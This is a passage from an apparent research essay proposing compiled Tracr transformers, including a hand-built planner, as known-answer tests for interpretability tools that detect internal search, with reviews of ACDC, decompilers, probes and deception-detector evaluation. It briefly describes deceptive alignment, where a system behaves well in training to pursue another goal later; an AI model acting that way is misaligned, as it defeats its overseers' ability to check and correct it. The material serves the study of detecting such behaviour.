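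*Clarifying mesa-optimization* similarly predicts that a general language model asked for a chess move and then a Go move would use a different circuit for each, although one search algorithm could handle both games. Such a network would have no single place to insert a new goal.

On the fixed map, the compiled planner that accepts any goal has 20 layers, while the one that stores only the plan for goal 5 has two, one of which is idle. Training that never varied the goal or the map would therefore provide little incentive to learn the larger network. If both varied, storing plans would become impractical and a general search would become worthwhile.

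## What have compiled models already shown about interpretability tools?

Researchers have used compiled models to test tools that find the important parts of a network, tools that translate weights back into code, and a tool that checks whether two networks use the same algorithm. The test programs do tasks such as sorting, counting and reversing lists. None of the programs the papers describe searches for a plan, but some take several steps. Several of the faults the tests exposed would also affect the six-state planner.

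### Finding a circuit whose parts are known

A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by removing connections. It treats the network as a graph of MLP layers and attention heads, with separate nodes for each head's queries, keys and values. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the value passing through each connection in turn with the value from a run on a different, "corrupted" input. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. The remaining connections form the circuit.

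On one task in the language model GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. However, Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by hand can include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. Their two Tracr models avoid this problem because the correct circuits are known. The circuit for `frac_prevs` has 10 connections, and the circuit for reversing a list, which requires computing the list's length first, has 15.

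Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which parts to keep by balancing accuracy against the number of parts. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters. It is the same as the popular method of attribution patching, except that it ignores signs. The table gives each method's score for recovering the correct connections, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.5. Scores can fall well below 0.5, partly because Conmy and colleagues calculate them pessimistically.

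| Method | `frac_prevs`, corrupted values | Reversal, corrupted values | `frac_prevs`, zeros | Reversal, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SP | 0.525 | 0.193 | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros. When it used values from another input instead, it did badly, and on reversal it scored lower than HISP. (The paper's main text says that ACDC beat both other methods on reversal, but its table of results contradicts this.) With zeros, ACDC also worked at a finer level of detail, identifying exactly the individual neurons and residual dimensions that each program uses.

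Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted runs by hand, because ACDC normally leaves out any component that depends only on token positions. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing such a component's value with one from another run changes nothing. This kind of omission is obvious in a compiled model because the researcher knows that the missing components are needed.

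The same problem would be serious for the six-state planner. If the map comes from the input and the goal is in the weights, the MLP layer that sets the starting distances reads only position numbers, so its output is the same on every run. Without the adjustment, ACDC would remove this layer, leaving a search with no goal. On the version with a fixed map, where every input is identical, it would remove the whole network.

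The results with zeros also show how a compiled model can mislead a tool designer. Zeroing a connection in a Tracr network switches it off cleanly because unused dimensions are normally zero, but in a trained network a value of zero may never occur. When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on three circuits that other researchers had found in trained language models, it did better with corrupted values than with zeros on all three.

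| Circuit in a trained model | Corrupted values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the documentation of a Python function | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Choosing a later year, as in "The war lasted from 1517 to 15…" | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Naming who received something in a sentence | 0.869 | 0.539 |

The comparison is not exact, because the correct answers for the trained models are less certain and the measure of output change was different. Still, choosing a setting from the two Tracr models alone would have meant picking the worse one for language models.

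Conmy and colleagues also built a tiny transformer by hand, without Tracr, in which two attention heads each output 1 and an MLP layer computes the "or" of their outputs. None of the three tools found both heads. ACDC removed the first head it tested, because the other was enough to keep the output at 1, and then kept the second. SP also found only one head, along with some unnecessary parts. HISP found neither, because when both inputs to the "or" are 1, a small change in either doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero.

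A planner contains similar redundancy wherever two routes are equally short. For example, if the goal is state 0, there are two-move routes from state 2 through either state 5 or state 1. Blocking one route leaves the distance at 2, so a tool that tests each route separately could indicate that the planner evaluates only one.

Tracr models may also be hard to study with gradients. When a position reads from exactly one other position, as in reversal and in the planner, Tracr's scaling makes the attention weights almost exactly 0 or 1. Small changes to the scores then have almost no effect, so a gradient method would have trouble detecting what determines where a head reads. This could be one reason HISP did poorly on reversal, although Conmy and colleagues did not test that explanation.

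### A larger set of test programs

Two programs are too few to evaluate a tool properly, and writing more takes time because RASP is an unusual language. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to get language models to write RASP programs for 121 simple tasks, such as replacing each element of a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72 by hand.

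They checked each generated program in five steps:

1. The program has to run without errors.
2. Its outputs have to match those of an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs.
3. It has to pass Tracr's own validator, which rejects some programs that Tracr would translate incorrectly.
4. Tracr has to compile it to weights without errors.
5. The compiled transformer has to give the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs.

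The last three steps are necessary because a correct RASP program doesn't guarantee a correct network. A compiled planner would need the same checks before anyone used it as a known answer.

Thurnherr and Scheurer then tested language models more systematically on 101 of the tasks, using the other 20 as prompt examples. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 57 with up to five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Its successes were mostly on easy programs, and it scored only 0.29 out of 1 when they weighted each task by the number of RASP operations in its program. Thurnherr and Scheurer suggest that the models had seen little RASP in training. These results are from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. GPT-6 Astra has since written the weights of a Breakout-playing network directly, which seems at least as hard as writing most short RASP programs.

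Most programs in the set use between 3 and 10 RASP operations, but the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled network has 2.7 million parameters. The set includes the compiled networks in PyTorch, formatted for the interpretability library TransformerLens, so researchers don't have to write their own adapter for Tracr's output.

*TracrBench* provides test material for interpretability tools but doesn't evaluate any. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend using the set to test tools, not to develop them, because it is small and Tracr's weights are much sparser and simpler than trained ones. Like Lindner and colleagues, they expect any tool that works on trained transformers to work on compiled ones too. The ACDC results support the recommendation but are a partial counterexample to the expectation. With corrupted values, ACDC did well on language models and badly on Tracr models, so a tool's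 failure on a compiled model may just mean that the tool's settings don't suit compiled weights.

Neither the ACDC paper nor *TracrBench* tests sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate features that share dimensions, or probes, which are small classifiers trained to read particular information from a network's internal values. An uncompressed Tracr model would be an easy test for both because each variable has its own dimensions. There are no overlapping features to separate, and a probe only has to find the right dimensions.

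### Recovering the program from the weights

A decompiler goes further than a circuit finder by reconstructing the program itself. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to do this. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled each with Tracr, and trained the decompiler to recover the program from the weights. The decompiler reads each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece. They tested it on 1,000 new programs.

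According to the paper's summary, the decompiler reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals, meaning they gave the same outputs. These two figures come from different tests. In one, the decompiler predicted each piece of the program after seeing the correct version of everything before it. In the other, it worked from its own earlier predictions.

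| Result | Sees the correct program so far | Sees its own output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Runs without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one, because someone decompiling an unknown network wouldn't have the correct program to give the decompiler. The decompiler probably did better on the last two measures in that column because it could keep each line consistent with its own earlier choices.

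Matching a program's outputs is weak evidence that a decompiler has detected search. In one of Thurnherr and Riesen's examples, the decompiler replaced a function that turns negative numbers into 0 with one that removes the minus sign. The mistake is harmless because that program's numbers are never negative. But the planner with a fixed map has the same outputs as a table of six stored actions, so a decompiler that returned the table would count as correct despite missing the search entirely. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, and about 5% were exact duplicates.

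The decompiler's training programs also would not have prepared it for a planner. Thurnherr and Riesen excluded programs with more than two operations that combine a pair of variables through a lookup table, because they can take several minutes to compile. The two-sweep planner has five of these operations, and even a one-sweep planner has three. Programs of 5 to 12 lines can take several steps, but Thurnherr and Scheurer point out that randomly generated programs often don't correspond to any realistic algorithm.

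*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), an earlier master's thesis at the University of Cambridge, was less successful. Baker trained decompilers on up to about 900,000 random programs. The best one predicted 73% of the individual pieces correctly but recovered only 0.3% to 0.4% of whole programs. Baker's programs were longer, up to 15 lines, and the decompiler predicted all the lines at once, so it couldn't use its prediction for one line when predicting the next. If it left out one line, every later line also shifted out of place and was scored as wrong.

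The most common errors involved elementwise operations. Tracr merges some of these into one MLP layer and runs others alongside unrelated operations, so the decompiler often couldn't tell how many there were. It also often chose the wrong function for an operation it had found. In the planner, the line that sets the goal is an elementwise operation. Its MLP layer does nothing else, so merging wouldn't hide it, but a decompiler that chose the wrong function for it would recover the search and get its goal wrong.

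Compiled weights are easier to decompile than trained ones. Their matrices are mostly zeros, as in `frac_prevs`, so the few remaining entries show directly what each matrix reads and writes. Each RASP operation also produces the same kind of pattern in every network, so the decompiler has a limited number of patterns to learn. Baker notes that fixed rules could even reverse Tracr's steps, but these rules would work only on Tracr's networks.

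Baker also trained decompilers on about 150,000 networks whose residual streams had been compressed into fewer dimensions with a learned matrix. These decompilers mostly memorised the training examples, even after Baker cut their size from 377 million parameters to 42 million. Baker suspects that random variation in the compression made each network unique, giving the decompiler something to memorise besides the program. Thurnherr and Riesen expect similar trouble with trained networks, and their decompiler is already about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles. Huang and colleagues instead recover RASP programs from small trained transformers by rewriting each network as a RASP program and then removing unnecessary parts.

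### Telling two algorithms apart

A test for search has to distinguish networks that give the same answers using different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to do this without a description of either algorithm. They call the resulting score congruity.

The method starts by making a variant of each network that uses the same algorithm but differs in other ways. It then checks whether the first network's internal values are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the second network, and does the same check for the second network. Two networks are similar if a linear transformation can turn one's internal values into the other's. If s is the average number of "yes" answers per pair of checks, then

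congruity = 1 − |s − 1|.

If the two networks use the same algorithm, each answer is effectively a coin flip, so s is about 1 and the congruity is about 1. If they use different algorithms, each network resembles its own variant more closely, so s is about 2 and the congruity is about 0.

To check the method against a known answer, Sun and Toneva wrote six multi-step RASP programs for one task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check the result in different ways. For instance, one checks whether the sorted numbers alternate between odd and even. The other two look for duplicates by comparing or counting elements.

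Sun and Toneva ran the test on networks trained to follow the same steps as the compiled programs, rather than on Tracr's weights directly. They trained 100 networks of different sizes for each program, using the method behind InterpBench, a collection of more realistic test networks with known algorithms. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate on the task, so accuracy was little help in telling which algorithm a network used.

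Networks from the same program had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among networks from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The method therefore separated the two general approaches almost completely, and its scores also reflected a step that the four sorting programs share. This is probably the most encouraging of these results for detecting search, because the programs have several steps and the tool had to distinguish networks that give identical answers.

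The known answer in such a test is the program as written, which may not do exactly what its author intended. For example, one of the sorting programs checks whether the differences between neighbouring numbers are all equal. Taken literally, this check would also accept a list of ten 3s, since all the differences are 0.

Sun and Toneva then applied the method to trained language models. On the task of naming who received something in a sentence, the average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier research, which found that the two families use different circuits for the task.

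Trained models, however, have no compiled program from which to make the variants. Sun and Toneva made them by changing components that seemed to have no effect on the task, so the method depends on identifying those components correctly. A circuit finder such as ACDC could wrongly mark the components that represent a planner's goal as unimportant. The variants might then plan for different goals while the method treated them as the same algorithm.

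## What could a compiled optimizer test in a detector?

A compiled optimizer could show whether a detector finds a search that is known to be there. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the one below, which uses the six-state planner, is a proposal with invented results.

A few projects come close. *Simple experiments with deceptive alignment*, a forum post, sets up a toy mesa-optimizer by hand. The task is to output a number close to zero, but the mesa-optimizer's goal is to output a number close to θ, which gradient descent adjusts during training. The post uses this setup to study deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later, but it doesn't test a detector. *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* works out on paper where a thermostat and a maze-solving planner would store their targets, but doesn't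 build either network.

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a conference talk, instead starts from a network that learned to plan through reinforcement learning (training by reward). The researchers identified its plans, its model of which action leads where, and a sort of value function. They suggest the network as a test case for automated interpretability tools. But the known answer comes from interpretability work, so that answer would leave out anything the researchers missed.

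### Why a detector needs a search that someone planted

When a tool finds no planning in a trained network, the network may not plan or the tool may not work, and it is hard to tell which. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) tested for planning in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, as the model chose rhymes. Six standard methods failed to redirect the rhymes at all, but a seventh, which uses cross-layer transcoders to break the network's activations into sparse features, succeeded.

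As a check, the researchers applied one of the failed methods to a fact. Injecting the difference between Gemma's activations for France and for Germany changed the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%. The same procedure stayed below 0.5% for each of 20 groups of rhymes. The method works on facts, but this check could not show whether it can detect planning, so a compiled planner would be a better check.

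Research on deception has the same difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that nobody can test such a detector properly without examples they are reasonably confident are strategic deception. A model told to play a deceiver might only be following instructions. Cooney, Africa and Irving report in *Did you lie?* that existing models trained to lie often don't believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier detection results, good or bad, hard to interpret. They built 13 new models and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs.

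Negative examples are at least as difficult, since a trained network that behaves simply could still contain a search. A compiler can supply both kinds by writing a search into one network and a table of stored answers into another.

### The labels that construction supplies

The most useful planner for a test reads its map from the input and stores its goal in the weights. It runs five sweeps and has 24 layers and 148 residual dimensions. Applying Tracr's rules by hand gives these labels for a goal of state 5.

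| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the network contain a search? | Yes, in the narrow sense |
| Which layers run it? | Layers 3 to 24, except five idle ones |
| Where is the goal? | In the lookup table of layer 2, which writes to two dimensions |
| Where is the transition table (the map)? | In 36 token dimensions, which 12 attention heads use to find each state's neighbours |
| Where are the candidate values? | In 54 dimensions, which hold the distances fetched from the neighbours |
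| What will it do if the goal becomes state 2? | On the example map, choose A, A, B, B, B, B |

For some trained networks, part of this list is known from the design. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a learning agent whose design includes a tree search over its internal representation of the environment. Its designers know that it searches and which component does the searching, but training determines what the values inside that component mean.

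### Two planners and a table

*Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, another forum post, proposes a benchmark with two sets of models that appear to do the same task. One set also performs some hidden computation, and a detector has to flag those models without flagging the others. The post suggests barring people from tuning the detector on example models beforehand, since there may be no similar examples when the detector is actually needed.

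For the planner, the test needs at least three networks. The first is the planner with goal 5. The second is a control with a single working layer, which looks up each state's action by position number and ignores the map. The third is a planner with goal 3, which picks the same actions as the goal-5 planner at states 0, 2, 3 and 4 on the example map. If the tester runs only that map and reads only those four states, they can't tell the networks apart by their outputs.

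| What the tester does | Planner, goal 5 | Planner, goal 3 | Stored table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the example map, reads states 0, 2, 3, 4 | B, A, A, A | B, A, A, A | B, A, A, A |
| Runs the example map, reads states 1 and 5 | A, A | B, B | A, A |
| Makes action A at state 2 lead back to state 2, reads state 2 | B | B | A |
| Looks for the position that starts at distance 0 | 5 | 3 | No distances |
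| Copies in the starting distances for goal 2, reads states 0, 2, 3, 4 | A, B, B, B | A, B, B, B | Nothing to replace |

Reading two more states distinguishes the planners from each other, and changing one entry of the map distinguishes both from the table. When action A no longer leads out of state 2, both planners leave through state 1, while the table still returns A. The activation swap in the last row makes the planners behave identically because they differ only in their starting distances.

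A detector has to reach these conclusions from the model's internals. The final distances should help because they change with the goal. At states 0, 2, 3 and 4, they are 2, 1, 1 and 1 for goal 5, but 1, 3, 0 and 3 for goal 3.

The stored table is an easy control because it is so small. A tool that simply flagged large, busy networks would also separate it from the planners. Three further controls would make the test harder:

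- A simulator that takes action A five times from every state and reports where it ends up. It uses the map and repeats a step, as the planner does, but never compares options.
- The thermostat from *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents*. It compares the room's temperature T with a target T* by computing ReLU(T* − T) and ReLU(T − T*), then turns on the radiator or the air conditioning according to which is larger. T* sits in two bias weights, so the network has a goal that someone could change, but it doesn't search.
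- A planner whose answer goes unused. Its last lookup table receives both the planned action and a stored one, and always returns the stored one. This network contains a search that has no effect on its behaviour, so changing the goal changes nothing.

The last control separates two claims that a detector might make, that a search is present and that the search controls the output.

### Trying some detectors on paper

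Some proposed detectors are simple enough to check against compiled networks by reasoning alone. An answer in the forum thread *Three questions about mesa-optimizers* suggests comparing a network's loss (its error score) on easy and hard inputs, apparently because a network that hasn't learned to search would do worse on the hard ones.

The five-sweep planner makes no mistakes on any map of six states, so it would pass the comparison. A planner with only two sweeps also searches, but it fails on hard maps because it computes two infinite distances and picks A by default when the goal is more than three moves away. The comparison would therefore miss it. The stored table is wrong about as often on easy maps as on hard ones, so it would also pass unless the tester checked how many mistakes it made overall.

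Probe results need similar care in interpretation. A commenter on *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* argues that if a linear probe can consistently read the solution to a hard problem from a network's activations, the network must have done nearly all the work of solving it. Another replies that the network might only be computing something correlated with the solution.

On the example map alone, a probe could appear to read state 0's distance from the stored table, because the distance is always 2. Varying the map removes that shortcut, but each state's token names its two neighbours, so a probe could still tell from the token whether state 5 is one move away, even in a network that never plans. Only decoding distances of two or more would be evidence of search.

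Saparov and colleagues' method of tracing a trained network's computation on individual inputs is another candidate. They used it to find out whether their networks had learned a correct algorithm or a heuristic, which is close to the question here. On the planner, it should show that each state reads from its two neighbours in every sweep, but it would need an extra step to identify the goal.

### Four scores and a hypothetical result

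The detection rate is the share of planners that the tool flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of controls that it flags. The third score measures how well the tool locates a part, such as the goal. If L is the set of dimensions it marks and T is the true set, then

overlap = |L ∩ T| / |L ∪ T|,

the number of dimensions in both sets divided by the number in either. The fourth is the tool's accuracy on the 30 action predictions for the other five goals.

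The results below are hypothetical and assume two invented tools, 20 planners and 20 controls. The last column gives the scores for flagging every network, marking every dimension and always predicting A.

| Score | Tool X | Tool Y | No insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners flagged | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Controls flagged | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Overlap with the goal's two dimensions | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
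| Actions predicted after a swap | 14 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

Tool X detects every planner but is useless. Tool Y misses three planners, but it marks only five dimensions as the goal, including the two correct ones, and it usually predicts what the network will do next.

The scores need these baselines. For example, overlap is misleading when the part a tool should find is a large share of the model. The planner searches in 17 of its 24 layers, so a tool that marked every layer would score 0.71, while one that marked 20 layers and got 15 right would score only 0.68. The goal is a better target because it occupies only 2 of 148 dimensions.

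Twenty controls are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Even if a tool flagged none of them, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Compiling more networks is easy, but testing 1,000 planners that differ only in their goals would be nearly the same as repeating one test 1,000 times. It would be better to include different kinds of search, such as the layouts that score all plans at once or join short routes.

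### What a pass or a failure would mean

If a detector misses the search in a compiled optimizer, the failure seems easy to interpret, because the network is small and tidy and certainly contains a search. *InterpBench* (2024) makes this argument about its 86 networks, which were trained to follow known circuits. It describes them as a worst-case check, on the grounds that a tool that can't find the right circuit in them won't give faithful results on the best language models.

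That argument is more convincing for those networks than for Tracr's. *InterpBench* measured its networks and found them comparable to ordinary trained ones, whereas a method designed for trained networks might fail on a Tracr model for irrelevant reasons. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack. ACDC is a partial example, since it did poorly on Tracr models with the setting that worked best for language models.

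The tester can check for this by running the same tool on a compiled network that doesn't plan, such as `frac_prevs`, and using it to look for a part known to be there. If the tool fails on both networks, it probably doesn't work on compiled weights, and its failure on the planner is weak evidence about how well it detects search. If it fails only on the planner, it has a fault that matters for detecting search, at least for this kind of planner.

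A pass is weaker evidence, which is why Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A tool could find the goal in an uncompressed planner by checking one dimension at a time, but that would not work in a network that spreads the goal over many shared dimensions.

The controls come from the same compiler as the planners, so a tool can't separate the two by recognising Tracr's style of weights. It could still rely on a feature specific to the compiled search, such as the map-reading weights copied in every sweep. The simulator also repeats its weights, which is another reason to include it.

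I would therefore consider a failure more informative than a success, provided the tool had first passed on a compiled network that contains no search.

### When the label is wrong

Construction doesn't guarantee that a label is right. *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* contains a small example. Its maze planner values a position by how close the mouse is to a yellow star:

V = −(|mouse x − star x| + |mouse y − star y|)

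Swapping the weights for the star and a red gem would send the mouse to the gem. The post instead proposes swapping the weights for the mouse and the gem. After that swap, V measures the distance between the gem and the star, which doesn't depend on where the mouse goes, so every plan would have the same value. The post warns that its details may be wrong, and running the network would have revealed this error.

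Tracr's labels can also mislead, since it reserves dimensions for some values that never occur. The planner with a fixed map and four sweeps has six dimensions for its final distances (0 to 4 and infinity), but with goal 5 it uses only three of them. A tool that correctly left out the other three would lose points, so the tester should remove unused dimensions from the labels before scoring. The labels need checking again if someone compresses a compiled model. Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but it seemed to store one variable as a single number instead of a one-hot vector.

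The label "search" also depends on a definition. A commenter under *Trying to make a treacherous mesa-optimizer* considers it reasonable to call an agent an optimizer if it reliably solves a maze, even without explicit internal search. By that standard, the stored table is an optimizer on the example map, and flagging it would not be a false alarm. The test should therefore state its definition in advance.

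The most direct check is to run the network on every possible input. A planner for four states has 65,536 maps, which take seconds to run. Six states have about 2.2 billion, which would take around six hours at 100,000 maps per second. For each map, the tester can compare the network's actions, and the distances it stores after each sweep, with those from an ordinary route-finding program.

Testing every input is impossible if inputs can have any length, for instance if they list the moves between the six states in any order and with repeats. Formal verification could help here. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic method for proving properties of programs in C-RASP, the counting variant of RASP. The method translates a program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software in which every variable is a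 stream of values. A C-RASP count, such as the number of x's so far, becomes a running total. The model checker Kind2 then tries to prove that a property holds for every possible input.

The method can prove that two programs accept the same inputs, or return an input that only one of them accepts. A C-RASP program gives a yes or no answer, so a planner would need a separate program for each question, such as whether to choose B from state 0. Kind2 could compare that program with a slower but more straightforward one that checks every route, and if their answers differed, it would return a specific map where they do.

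Jiang and colleagues' results also show why testing on samples isn't enough. For one language, the C-RASP program they generated from examples classified all 200 held-out examples correctly but got two of the 800 training examples wrong. In a separate experiment, they used Kind2 to find smaller programs provably equivalent to a given one. This succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within 300 seconds, with verification taking 10 to 91 seconds.

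Those languages were simple, such as balanced brackets, and a planner with around 50 variables would probably be harder. No method can settle every such question about C-RASP programs, so Kind2 might never return an answer. Even a proof would cover only the program, so the tester would still have to run the compiled network.

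## How do compiled weights differ from trained ones?

An interpretability tool may succeed on a compiled planner partly because Tracr's weights are tidy. Lindner and colleagues expect that compiled models will always be simpler than real ones and will fit more neatly into researchers' existing ideas about transformers.

The table lists nine differences, which result from Tracr's design. Their effects on tools are mostly inferred from that design, because researchers seem to have measured them only for a few circuit finders, such as ACDC.

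| Trait of Tracr's models | Cause | Likely effect on tools |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly zero weights | Each matrix connects only the dimensions it needs | Helps methods that look for a few strong connections |
| Separate dimensions for every variable | Tracr never reuses space | Helps probes, and leaves sparse autoencoders nothing to separate |
| One value per dimension or neuron | One-hot encodings and lookup tables | Helps tools that inspect one neuron at a time |
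| Almost all-or-nothing attention | Tracr multiplies selector scores by 100 | Helps people who read attention patterns, but hinders gradient methods |
| One job per head | Tracr translates each aggregate separately | Helps tools that label whole heads |
| No layer norm | Compiled models depend on exact values | Helps methods that add up each layer's contribution |
| No probabilities in the output | RASP programs return one definite answer | Hinders methods that track how an answer builds up |
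| Idle layers | Attention and MLP layers have to alternate | Helps circuit finders, which can discard these layers safely |
| No backups or leftover heuristics | The network contains only what the programmer wrote | Helps tools that remove one part at a time |

### Zeros, separate dimensions and single neurons

In the planner that reads its map from the input, the heads that look up where action A leads have a scoring matrix with 21,904 entries. Tracr's rules make only 37 of them nonzero, one for each of the 36 possible tokens and one for the beginning-of-sequence token. The entry for the token (1, 3) points to position 1, so a reader could work out what every token means from these entries. Ordinary training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so a trained head has no such short list of nonzero entries.

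The zeros in the compiled weights depend on each value having its own dimension. Rotating the planner's residual stream to mix all 148 dimensions, and adjusting the weights to compensate, would leave the outputs unchanged and the variables still at right angles to each other. But it would spread each value across many dimensions and remove most of the zeros. A probe would still work because it learns which combination of dimensions to read, but a tool that checks one dimension at a time would probably fail.

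Trained networks can also store information in an unexpected form. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They then used linear probes to study how its 576-dimensional residual stream represents the board.

Probes for the digit in each cell were right at most 80% of the time. In the middle layers, probes were perfectly accurate at detecting which digits could still go in a cell and whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit. The network seems to store the 243 combinations of a digit and a row, column or box, and to derive the 729 combinations of a digit and a cell from them.

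The evidence comes from the directions that the probes learned. Suppose the direction for "a 3 could go in this cell" is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box. The directions for two cells should then have a cosine of 1/3 if the cells share exactly one of the three, and 2/3 if they share exactly two (a cosine of 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65.

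Tracr would not save dimensions this way on its own. If a program kept a yes/no variable for each of the 729 candidates, Tracr would reserve space for all of them, which would take more dimensions than the trained network has.

In a compiled planner, the researcher knows the program's variables and can probe for them by name. A trained planner might store something related to the goal instead of the goal itself, such as which states are close to it, so a probe for the goal could do badly.

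Probes can also fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained the row, column and box probes on starting boards, then applied them to later steps of the same puzzles. The probes' accuracy fell towards zero as the board filled up. Their directions still separated present digits from absent ones almost perfectly, but the best cut-off had moved. Tracr's one-hot dimensions only take the values 0 and 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 always works.

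Some neurons in trained networks do have a single clear function. In the last MLP layer of the Sudoku network, 91 of the 3,456 neurons each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Together they cover all 81 cells, and they resemble the hidden units in Tracr's lookup tables. Inspecting neurons one by one would find them, but it probably wouldn't show how the network stores the board.

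### Attention that does more than one thing

Tracr's all-or-nothing attention makes the planner's map visible in the attention patterns, but it hinders gradient methods. By the softmax formula, when a position selects one other position, the derivative of the attention weight with respect to the selected score is only about 2 × 10⁻²².

Strong attention is a less reliable sign of importance in trained networks than in compiled ones. In networks that Saparov and colleagues trained to find routes, a position sometimes attended strongly to every position except one, and the useful information came from that one. They therefore tested each attention weight both by setting it to zero and by raising it to the largest value in its row. A tool that equates strong attention with importance could work perfectly on Tracr's models and still give wrong results on these networks.

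Trained heads can also use graded scores. Huang and colleagues recovered a program from a small transformer that had learned to write out a list of numbers in sorted order. One head gives its highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and lower scores to numbers further above it. An MLP then sharpens the resulting mixture into a single number. Given the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the network writes 4, then 9 as the next number up, and so on. Tracr's sorting program relies on counting instead.

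The same work shows why a trained head is hard to label. In the first layer, a head's score for a pair of positions is the sum of four terms, each comparing the token or index at the reading position with the token or index at the other position. Apart from the correction for the beginning-of-sequence token, a Tracr head in that layer uses only one of these terms. In deeper layers, a trained head can also compare the outputs of every earlier head, so the number of terms grows quickly.

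The Sudoku network's heads are more specialised than that, but they don't follow Tracr's pattern of one job per head. Many attend mainly to a single box or to a group of three rows or columns. Several heads attend to some of the same regions, and some heads spread their attention more widely. A tool that gives every head one label would therefore look more accurate on a compiled model than on this one.

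### Layer norm and probabilities

Tracr's models have no layer norm, so a researcher can simply add up what each layer wrote to the residual stream. In most trained networks, the researcher also has to account for layer norm's rescaling, as Kniazev and Fijalkow did when they calculated how much the 91 neurons affect the Sudoku network's answer.

Huang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by replacing layer norm's input-dependent scale with a fixed one. They continued only if the network's predictions still matched the original on at least 90% of inputs. They report that other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work with fixed scales with little loss in performance, so layer norm may not be a serious obstacle. In their own experiments, though, layer norm stopped them from recovering programs from five networks that otherwise seemed good candidates.

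A language model also differs from a RASP program in its output. It gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Lindner and colleagues point out that circuits in real models often work by raising some tokens' probabilities and lowering others, which RASP can't express.

One head in the Sudoku network covers columns 4 to 6. For each of these columns, it lowers the scores for placing digits the column already contains and raises the scores for digits it lacks. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced this head's output with its average, the scores of illegal moves in those columns rose by 1.43, while those in other columns fell by 0.17. The network's answer emerges gradually. Among cells with only one possible digit, the right digit already had the highest score in 98.77% of cases before the last MLP layer. The neurons in that layer then raise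 the scores of all nine digits for the cell by about 3, which favours that cell over others without changing the order of its digits.

Researchers often study this kind of build-up with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer. It would show almost nothing in the compiled planner. Only the last table writes to the action's dimensions, so A and B stay at zero until layer 24, even though the distances that determine the choice are ready earlier. A tester could wrongly conclude that the network does all its planning in the last layer.

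### Idle layers, backups and leftover habits

Six of the planner's 24 layers are idle. A circuit finder can remove them without changing the model's output, so some of its correct answers are trivial.

Trained networks also contain parts they don't need, but these are harder to identify because they still do something. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer transformer to find the most frequent character in a string. After pruning, both reduced to the same three-line program. Most of the larger network was unnecessary for the task, but its weights weren't zero, and separating out the useful parts took a special search.

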